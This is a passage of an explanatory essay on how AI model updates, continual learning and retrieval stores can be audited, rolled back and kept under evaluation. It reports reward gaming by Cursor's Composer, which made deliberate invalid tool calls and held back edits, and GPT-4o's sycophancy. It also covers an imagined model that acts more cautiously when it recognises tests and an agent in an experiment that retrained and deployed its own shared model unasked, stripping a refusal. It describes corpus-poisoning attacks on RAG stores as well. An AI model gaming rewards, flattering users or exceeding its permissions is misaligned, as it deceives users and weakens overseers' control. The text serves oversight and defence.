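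Providers could remove much of this guesswork. Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from its files. A tester who records the hash can later check that the deployed model is identical to the one tested. No other company in their sample offers an equivalent.

### Removing an adapter

How easily a provider can undo an update depends on how it stored the change. For the most common kind of adapter, the formula is

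W′ = W + BA

where W is one of the model's tables of weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables that, multiplied together, give a table the same size as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 gives B eight columns and A eight rows, which makes 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only B and A.

While the adapter remains separate, the software computes the contributions of W and BA and adds them. Switching off the adapter restores the original model exactly, because W is unchanged.

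A company may instead merge the adapter, storing W + BA as a single table so that the model runs a little faster. If it kept B and A, it can try to subtract BA later, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding a change of 0.5 to a weight of 0.0123 gives 0.5123, which the computer stores as 0.512. Subtracting 0.5 then gives 0.012, losing the last digit of the original weight. Such errors are usually tiny, but only a checkpoint saved before the merge guarantees that the company can restore the original weights exactly. Subtraction has a more serious problem if the company trains the merged model further.

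### Why a later subtraction fails

For example, a model might have a single weight w that starts at 0. Each training step subtracts 0.5 (the step size) times the slope of the loss from w. The first example has the loss (w − 4)²/2, with slope w − 4, and the second has the loss (w − 6)²/2, with slope w − 6.

First step: w = 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 4) = 2

Second step: w = 2 − 0.5 × (2 − 6) = 4

The company now learns that the first example was bad. The first step added 2, so subtracting it gives 4 − 2 = 2. But if the company had skipped the first example, training on the second alone would have given

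w = 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 6) = 3

The subtraction gives the wrong result because the second step depended on the first. The second step added 2 to a weight of 2, but it would have added 3 to a weight of 0. The first step therefore raised the final weight by only 1, and in this toy case the company could work that out and subtract 1 instead of 2. In a language model, billions of weights influence one another over thousands of steps, and there is no comparably simple correction.

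### Rollback and unlearning

If the company had saved a checkpoint before the first step, it could restore w = 0 and train on the second example again, reaching 3. Rolling back and retraining is dependable, but the company has to repeat all the good training that came after the bad, which may be very expensive for a large model.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of selected training data while keeping everything else. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as exact if it produces the same distribution of possible weights as retraining without the unwanted data.

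A common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples, so that the model fits them worse. In the toy case, each unlearning step for the first example changes w by 0.5 × (w − 4). The target is 3, but w is at 4, so every step is zero and w never moves. Had the model seen the same two examples in the opposite order, w would have ended at 3.5. The target would still be 3, but the same procedure would take w to 3.25, then 2.875, then 2.3125, overshooting the target at the second step.

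Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved a general version of this for linear regression models with more weights than the data can pin down. If two such models learned the same data in opposite orders, then after enough steps of gradient ascent the distance between their predictions is at least

C × (1 + r)²ᵗ

where t is the number of steps and C and r are positive constants. The distance grows exponentially, so the two can't both continue to match the retrained model. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the data to be kept, but these become expensive as that data grows.

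The researchers found the same dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on general instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests, changing only when the refusals came. Then they tried to make it unlearn the refusals. The resulting loss of accuracy in mathematics varied by more than 20% with the order of training. In nearly every case, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the refusals came first and by 2.9 if they came last. A provider that notices a bad update immediately may therefore find it especially hard to unlearn, but a rollback at that point also discards the least later work.

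Knowledge may come back even when unlearning appears to work. Xu and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, in which a model stops giving an answer but someone may still be able to recover it. Testers can tell the two apart by rephrasing the question, trying to extract the information, or training the model a little more, then checking whether the old answers return. Yu and colleagues tested rephrasing on a smaller Llama model that had learned two wordings of the same unsafe answers. They made it unlearn one wording under six different orders of training, and the other wording survived in four of them.

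A wrong answer can also pass for successful forgetting. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied three unlearning methods to two models that had learned facts about fictional authors. Afterwards, the models tended to make up new facts about the authors instead of declining to answer. The researchers scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones, so a confident invention would count as forgetting. If a real person had asked for the facts to be removed, the model might now be spreading falsehoods about them. An agent could also find the original facts again in its memory or through a tool, which is one reason the researchers conclude that testing the model alone can't establish removal from a whole system.

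### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI undid an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

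The update did well on the standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no power to block the release. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

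The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, to reduce the harm quickly. This changed the model's context but left the faulty weights in place. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI could roll back the update without knowing which change had caused the problem. A week after the release, it could still say only that each may have contributed. The rollback also removed the update's improvements.

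OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other metrics look good. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that it had explained too little about the changes in its release notes.

OpenAI also reported that users' stored memories had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring the old weights alone would not have deleted anything ChatGPT saved to memory while the sycophantic version was running.

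## Models whose weights keep changing while in use

The GPT-4o update was a single event, but continual learning makes such updates routine. The provider starts collecting data for the next update as soon as it releases one, so the weights may never stay the same long enough for anyone to examine them thoroughly.

### How an evaluation expires

A government institute that tests a frozen model can assume that users will get the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that continual learning breaks this assumption. Users' conversations change the weights, and after enough updates the test report no longer describes the model they are using. The updates can also change the effects of safety training, because the model's refusals of harmful requests depend on the same weights.

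The essay's example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from use for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users, most of them with an honest purpose, object when it refuses a request. If training rewards whatever satisfies users, CodeBot will refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. It might also learn to recognise test questions by their formal style and answer them more cautiously than ordinary ones.

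CodeBot is invented, but parts of the story have precedents. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and OpenAI suspects that a reward based on users' ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. It is unclear how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative refers to a "half-life" but gives no estimate, and a model might well learn for months without getting worse at anything the tests measured. More frequent testing would help to settle this if the test conversations stay out of the training data. Otherwise the model may learn to pass the tests without being safe.

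### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, the code editor company, has published an unusually detailed account of learning from live users. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

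0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training pushes the model to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated, but it works on the same principle. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

This kind of training needs frequent releases. The software uses the results of the model's own choices to estimate how to improve the weights. Once the weights change, the old results come from a different model, so Cursor has to release the new model to users to get fresh data. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

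Composer, Cursor's coding agent, goes through a longer version of the same loop, which Jackson and colleagues say takes about five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the agent's work, and data pipelines turn these records into reward signals. After updating the weights, Cursor runs its test suites, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, to look for tasks on which the new version does significantly worse than the old. It releases the checkpoint only if the results are good.

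Composer's weights stay fixed between releases, so they don't change in the middle of a conversation, and each new set must pass a check before release. The reward signal is so noisy that training needs large batches, which probably limits how much any one user can influence the new weights.

Cursor checked the benefit with an A/B test, in which some users get one version and some get another. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error. All three figures measure product quality, as does CursorBench. Cursor may also run safety tests, but its account of the cycle mentions none. If the user doesn't notice a security flaw in an edit, the edit stays in the code, so the reward could count it as a success.

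### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour the designers never meant to reward. Cursor's model Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

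In the other case, asking the user a clarifying question was safer for Composer than making a risky edit, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and code it never wrote couldn't count against it. Tab's reward deliberately has a similar effect, since showing nothing earns more reward than showing a suggestion that will probably fail. But a quirk in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to hold back never reversed, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

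Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes such gaming more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, whereas a programmer whose code doesn't work will complain. This is a fair point about failures that users can see and dislike, but complaints offer little protection against flattery, which GPT-4o's users often rated highly, or against harm to someone outside the conversation.

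Feedback will also become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks. Users currently respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but an agent that works alone for several hours will get feedback on finished work. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would require an overseer to follow several changing models instead of one.

### Which tests fit into five hours

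A release every five hours means up to 4.8 checkpoints a day. Suppose a thorough safety evaluation takes 24 hours. By the time one checkpoint's evaluation finishes, four newer checkpoints have gone out. The provider could run about five evaluations at once so that every checkpoint gets a result, but each result would come a day after release. If the provider instead held back every checkpoint until its evaluation finished, each release cycle would take about 29 hours, and the model would get roughly a sixth as many updates.

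Dividing the tests is more practical. Those that run every cycle have to be automatic and quick to score. For example, the provider could send each new checkpoint a fixed set of a few thousand harmful and harmless requests, check whether it stays within the limits on its tools, and scan the code it writes for known security flaws. The provider can split this work across many machines. It should also watch simple counts from live use, such as the share of broken tool calls, since a count like this revealed the decline in Composer's edits.

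Slower tests can run on frozen copies of the model, perhaps daily or weekly. These include attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, long tasks in realistic settings and searches for behaviour that appears only after an unusual trigger. *Thomson* (2026) uses "continual learning" to mean further training of an existing checkpoint rather than learning in use, but its evaluation gives an idea of the work involved. The evaluation covers six areas, including one in which practising lawyers write their own prompts and judge the answers. The paper also stresses that testers have to establish what changed from the starting checkpoint as well as how good the final model is.

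Periodic tests can catch faults late. If the provider freezes a copy every 24 hours and tests it for 24 hours, a fault that enters just after one copy is frozen will first appear in the next, and the test result will arrive when the fault has been in service for nearly 48 hours. The provider would then have to go back to the last copy that passed, losing about nine releases, or, if it has kept every checkpoint in between, search them for the first bad one.

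### Four proposals for keeping evaluations valid

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on drift, logs of updates, separate components for safety and learning, and continuous certification. It admits that none of these is fully developed.

**Drift limits** would require a model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would trigger a new evaluation if it strayed too far. Counting how much the weights have moved is of little use, since a small change can have a large effect. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure of behaviour instead:

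D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the kind of outcome version t produces, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. D is the share of requests whose outcome changes from one version to the next. A change isn't necessarily bad, but it shows which requests to inspect. The measure misses changes in the content of an answer, so D would be zero for a model that switched from giving safe advice to giving dangerous advice.

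Comparing each version only with the last is risky because small declines can add up unnoticed. Suppose a model initially refuses 98% of harmful requests, and this rate falls by 0.1 of a percentage point with every release. With 1,000 test requests, chance alone will typically shift the measured difference between two versions by up to about 0.6 of a point, so no single comparison will reveal the decline. After 30 releases, which takes just over six days at Cursor's pace, the refusal rate is down to 95%. A comparison with the original version would show this drop clearly. Drift limits should therefore apply to the total change since the last full evaluation.

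A single overall score can also hide changes in individual tendencies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown and passing up chances to gain more access. The researchers estimated how much apparent drift was noise, and induced drift of known strength to test their instrument's sensitivity. In one comparison, a single score would have missed a real change because only a few of the tendencies had shifted. A provider would do better to set a separate limit for each tendency.

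**Update logs** would record what the model learned from deployment. A complete log for Cursor would hold billions of tokens per cycle, far too much for a person to read, and much of it would be customers' code, which raises privacy problems. It would still let the company retrain without a bad batch of data. A much shorter log of the rules for rewarding or discarding examples, and of every change to them, might be more useful for finding faults. Both of Composer's tricks came from those rules, and an inspector could read the log in an afternoon.

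**Separate components** would keep the weights behind safe behaviour fixed while other weights learn. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a similar design, Google's Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Separating the components would make an update easier to remove, as with an adapter. But the model's answers depend on both parts, so freezing one can't guarantee safe behaviour if the other overrides it. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, also warned Transformer that a model with several learning systems can become very hard to control, because it may be unclear which one caused a mistake.

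*SoftModel* (2026) instead separates the model in time, with all learning done in a working copy. The copy that serves users changes only when an update passes a gate, and the provider can return to any earlier approved version. The system keeps its test data out of all training. To avoid forgetting, it retrains on its whole record each time, which takes little compute because the models are only kilobytes in size. Doing that every five hours would take too much compute for a company with a large language model, but the company could still use the gate and keep its test data out of training.

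**Continuous certification** would replace a single approval with permanent, real-time monitoring of the model's behaviour. Regulators would need lasting access to the weights and training data, and so a much closer relationship with the provider than a one-off audit requires. They still couldn't fully evaluate each checkpoint, so they would probably certify the provider's process, including its gate, its drift limits and its ability to stop a release, and give each full evaluation an expiry date.

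The initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could eventually make the checks faster. If researchers knew that fifty particular internal features produced refusals, software could check that those features were intact after every update, and might detect a change before it showed in the model's answers. There is no mature method yet for tracking such features as a model learns.

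### An agent that retrained its own model

All of these proposals assume that the provider decides when a model learns. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported an experiment in which a maintenance agent decided instead. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system in which one instance of an open-weight model ran a coding agent and another ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Both instances loaded their weights from the same checkpoint.

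The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. Since no model could have seen kelp in training, the application got 0% of the held-out test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. They didn't mention training, changing weights or deploying a new model, but the agent had access to the application's code, the evaluation and training tools, and the weights, and it could deploy a model.

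The agent concluded that the shared model was the problem, fine-tuned it and replaced it with the fine-tuned version. The new version served the application and would also run future instances of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested training, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update.

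The researchers also showed that such an update can do damage well beyond the original repair. One updated model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

The researchers had given the agent access to everything it needed, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in real companies. It does show that ordinary permissions can combine into one that nobody meant to grant. Training and deploying models are both normal engineering work, and a company might have approved each for good reasons.

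Irregular recommends that the company decide whether the agent's task includes changing the model, and that somebody evaluate and approve the resulting model before it goes into service. A sensible way to enforce the approval step is to give the agent no access to the live checkpoint, so that it can propose a new model but a person has to install it. The evaluation should also cover every service that shares the weights. In this experiment, a tester who checked only kelp queries could have seen a successful repair and missed the lost refusal.

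### Whether frontier models learn this way

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any general-purpose frontier model keeps updating its weights from live use. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for such models, and in June Goemans and colleagues described current language models as largely static. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) still treats training a model once and then freezing it as normal practice. The paper introduces a research model that edits its own weights and, in one test, repairs a damaged copy of itself.

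Composer learns from live use, but it is a specialised coding model. Version 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open checkpoint from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. A provider could in principle be updating a general model in secret, but several updates a day would be hard to hide from outsiders who check the model's log probabilities every hour, as Chauvin and colleagues did.

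Researchers disagree about how hard the technical problem is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Google's Nested Learning gives a model fast weights that absorb new information and slow weights that preserve the old, but Liu told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

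### Whether memory and long context are enough

People also disagree about whether models need to learn this way at all. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" on the way to general intelligence, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. In their view, workers are valuable largely because of what they learn on the job, and a model that only consults notes never gets better at the work itself. Liu adds that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was solving. No existing system has shown that it can do this.

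Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that continuing to scale existing systems will be enough to produce something "indistinguishable" from human learning. By early 2026, some models could hold one to two million tokens in their context, and a searchable store can hold far more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. That could be true even if Patel is right that something important is missing.

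*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of adapting Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, to a series of changing tasks. Some methods rewrote the model's instructions and left its weights unchanged, while others trained the weights.

In one experiment, a model had to learn tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%. Nearly all of this gain disappeared once GEPA moved on to biology. Self-distillation, which trains the weights while pulling the model towards its own earlier answers, was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

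The methods ranked differently on facts that change over time. The researchers collected facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, along with others that had stayed the same. GEPA was best at learning the new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, apparently because blending the new material with the model's earlier beliefs corrupted them. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, learned new facts without this trade-off. But it did badly at predicting share prices from companies' annual reports, where the reward was mostly noise. In that test, self-distillation's score on future years rose from about 50% to about 62%.

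Written advice and weight training both helped agents that performed chains of actions in an email program. A playbook of written advice raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% without changing its weights. Training a smaller model's weights on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate on three-step chains from zero to 40.0%.

The researchers conclude that instructions alone are not enough in most of these settings. That is reasonable for the methods they tried, but it doesn't settle the wider dispute. They used one small model for most of the work, and a frontier model may make much better use of written instructions. They also made each method carry a single set of instructions from task to task. A real product could save the financial instructions before starting on biology and load them again when someone asks about finance.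 The comparison also didn't include a searchable document store, which would be the obvious way to keep up with changes in Wikipedia.

An overseer still has reason to prefer notes and documents to training where they work about as well. Evaluations can go out of date either way, though. *Context Scaling* (2026) points out that stored memories and summaries can gradually change what a model refuses, or how readily it defers to users, while its weights stay the same. It recommends keeping versions of both the memories and the checkpoints, with a separately auditable way to roll back each.

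## Retrieval stores: changing what a model looks up

Instead of training its email assistant on the returns policy, the shop could put the policy in a retrieval store and edit the document whenever the policy changes. Engineers call this approach retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### From document to answer

To ingest the document, the software reads the file, extracts the text and records where it came from. It then splits the text into passages, often a paragraph each. An embedding model computes each passage's embedding, which the software stores in an index. Many indexes link each passage to its nearest neighbours, so that a search can follow the links towards the question instead of comparing it with every passage. This is fast but can occasionally miss the best match.

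When a customer asks something, the software computes an embedding q for the question and scores each candidate passage d, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d means multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results, and |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Some systems then use a second model to reorder the best candidates.

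The software must also apply access rules, so that a customer's question can't bring up the staff salary list. If it applies the rules only after choosing the best passages, it may discard most of them and leave the model with too few. Applying the rules earlier lets permitted passages take those places. Either way, two people can ask the same question and get different answers, so an inspector looking into a complaint needs to test with the permissions of the person who made it. Finally, the software puts the k highest-scoring passages into the context, and the model writes its answer.

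In a toy version, embeddings have only two entries and k is 1. A customer asks how long they have to return a jacket, and the question's embedding is (4, 3). The retrieval store holds two documents until an employee uploads a third.

| Document | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers can return clothing within 30 days." | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.960 |
| "Parcels arrive within three working days." | (0, 1) | 3/5 = 0.600 |
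| Added later: "Proposal: jackets, 14 days to return." | (15, 8) | 84/85 = 0.988 |

Before the upload, the model reads the policy and answers 30 days. Afterwards it reads only the proposal and will probably answer 14 days. The proposal is a genuine document, but it ranks first because it resembles the question more closely than the policy does. If k were 2, the model would receive both documents and have to choose between them. Deleting the proposal restores the old ranking exactly.

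### What an inspector can read

A well-kept store makes this kind of change easy to audit. Each document has a version history showing who edited it and when, along with a hash of each approved version. A query log links each answer to the passages behind it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) lists what the operator needs to trace a bad answer: the question and answer, the document identifiers, the points where the software split the documents, and the exact text that went into the context. An identifier alone isn't enough if someone has since edited the document. The log should be append-only, so that nobody can quietly revise it, and it needs access limits of its own because it contains customers' questions.

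With these records, an inspector can find out whether a wrong answer came from the search or from the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for this. If the retrieved passages lacked the necessary information, the search failed. If they contained it but don't support the answer, the model failed. If neither is true, a person should check whether the answer was actually wrong. The rule was right for 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes. Inspectors need to know the cause because editing documents won't fix a model that doesn't use them. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals to answer even though the answer was in its context.

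Document histories don't record every change that can affect answers, however. Suppose the shop adopts a new embedding model that moves the proposal to (24, 7) and, for simplicity, leaves the other embeddings unchanged. The proposal's similarity falls to 0.936 and the assistant goes back to answering 30 days, though nobody has edited a document. A new way of splitting text could separate "Customers can return clothing within 30 days" from the next sentence, "This does not apply to sale items", and the assistant might then promise refunds on sale items. Changes in ranking can also affect answers. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that a ranking that took account of dates reduced errors caused by outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate.

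The operator should log the versions of the embedding model, the splitting rules and the ranking method, as well as k, the number of passages retrieved. Switching embedding models usually requires recomputing the whole index, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. Keeping the old index for a while lets the operator switch back.

### Citations and causes

Many systems cite a passage for each claim, which helps readers check an answer but doesn't establish that the answer came from that passage. The model may have drawn the answer from its training and then picked a passage that appeared to support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) called this post-rationalization and introduced a test for it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) refined the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

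Khan and Bhuyan gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, five passages and asked it to cite one for every sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added the four words to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, though the article was still in the context. Citations moved in this way in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test measured how easily planted words can change a citation, so the rate of misleading citations in ordinary use could be quite different.

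A better test of cause is to remove the passage and run the question again. If the answer changes consistently across several runs, the passage probably mattered. But removing a passage may change nothing if another passage states the same fact or if the fact is in the weights. Attribution programs automate such tests and give each passage a score, but *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) had to adapt several of them to distinguish answers that came from the passages from those that came from the weights.

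### Harmless documents and refusals

A model can become less safe when it reads from a store, even a trustworthy one. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it was still 7.9% when the paragraphs appeared to be safe. For GPT-4o with safe paragraphs, the share rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, whereas for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

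The researchers saw models use innocent material in harmful ways. For example, one model used a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS to produce advice on evading pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their own knowledge after being told to use only the documents. A single paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and more paragraphs tended to make it worse. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources. However, they counted a paragraph as harmful only if two automated judges both flagged it, so their definition of a safe paragraph was fairly generous.

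Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes more carefully in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, putting 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and controlling which documents each model saw. Documents that contained the answer made every model less safe. Documents on the same topic without the answer had little effect on three models and a slight effect on a fourth, but clearly increased harmful answers from Qwen-2.5-7B. Unrelated documents made all five models safer than having no documents, so longer context alone can't explain the loss of safety.

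In many of the refusals with unrelated documents, the model said only that it couldn't find the information. Such a refusal may disappear once somebody uploads the missing article. When given Wikipedia documents that included the answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 41.3% of the harmful questions correctly, compared with 6.4% without documents. An operator who tests refusals may therefore get a different result after the store's documents change, even if the model stays the same.

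Harmless documents therefore seem to weaken safety in some models but not all. Both studies used small or fairly old models, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial ones because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms. The results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, but they are still a good reason to test a model together with its documents.

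### How few documents can change an answer

Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a store so that the system gives an answer the attacker has chosen. Most recent work starts from PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2025. The planted text has to rank highly for a particular question and make the model give the attacker's answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), Zhang, Xin and colleagues repeated the attack with five planted texts per question and obtained the false answer for 77% to 98% of the questions, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack. Their system retrieved five passages for each question, so the planted texts could fill all five places.

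An attack on a retrieval store can succeed with one false document. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single false document per question and succeeded 61% to 91% of the time against four small models. But two of their three stores held no more than 200 genuine passages, and the success rate was lowest in the third, which held about 9,000. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that 13 kinds of attack worked well on standard datasets but much less well on expanded versions.

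A large store can still be vulnerable. A planted passage only has to outscore the kth-best genuine passage for a question to enter the context. If a store of eight million documents contains just two about jacket returns, the rest offer little protection on that topic. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, attacks succeeded even in a store of more than 8.5 million texts.

Outdated documents can do similar damage without an attacker. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. They gave GPT-5.5 one outdated document for each of 83 medical questions that it had answered correctly without help, and it then got 74 wrong. Instructions to follow the document raised the rate of such errors from 30% to 66% for a Llama model and from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model.

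The largest Llama and Qwen models switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases once they were given a small table showing when the old advice stopped applying. Adding dates to the documents helped only a little. A store should therefore record an expiry date for each document where possible, and include that date in the passage the model reads.

### Screening passages and tracing bad answers

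Operators can try to catch planted passages after the search and before the model answers. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes the group that is most suspiciously large, tightly packed and close to the question. With this filter, GPT-5 gave the attacker's false answer to between 0% and 13% of questions under three kinds of attack with five planted texts. The filter also removed up to 10% of the genuine passages.

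*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for words that strongly influence the answer and recur in several passages. At a balanced setting, its method detected about 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless searches. That false positive rate rose to 39% when several genuine passages agreed on the answer, though this figure comes from only 17 sets of passages. Documents in a well-run company document store normally agree, so the method could raise too many false alarms there.

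Both methods rely on planted passages resembling one another. GuardRAG never removes a group of fewer than three passages, so it would miss a single planted document like those Lu and colleagues used. It would also miss a single outdated policy.

Tracing begins after someone reports a wrong answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* describes a method called RAGOrigin, which sorts the store's texts by similarity to the question and divides them into batches. The model answers from one batch at a time until enough batches no longer produce the wrong answer. RAGOrigin then scores each text in the tested batches on three things: how close its embedding is to the question's, how well its meaning matches the question, and how much it pushes a model towards the wrong answer. Finally, it separates the high-scoring texts from the rest.

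On the two datasets with the most detailed results, RAGOrigin correctly classified 97% to 100% of the texts across nine attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones. In one of these attacks, an earlier tracer, RAGForensics, missed 79% of the planted texts on one dataset and 87% on the other, apparently because instructions inside them interfered with the model doing the tracing. Removing the texts RAGOrigin identified cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. A trace took about two seconds on a powerful server and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

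These results depend on the researchers' choice to test wrong answers that they knew came from planted texts. A real complaint may concern an error that came from the model itself rather than from any document. Users may also file false complaints to get a genuine document removed. It would be sensible to quarantine a suspect document and ask the question again before deleting anything. Cui and Liu's method narrows the search to the few words responsible by masking parts of a passage and asking the model again, so the operator can correct one sentence and keep the rest of the document. The method replays a single answer from its logged passages, which is much easier than replaying a whole system.

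### Deleting a document everywhere

The shop has to remove its 14-day proposal from several places. If the file stays in the shared drive, the next scheduled ingestion will put it back in the store. If the employee deletes only the file, its passages and embeddings may remain in the index. Even after the index is clean, customers may still get the answer "14 days" from a cache that holds earlier search results or complete answers. Replicas, the extra copies that spread the load or protect against failure, also take time to receive the deletion.

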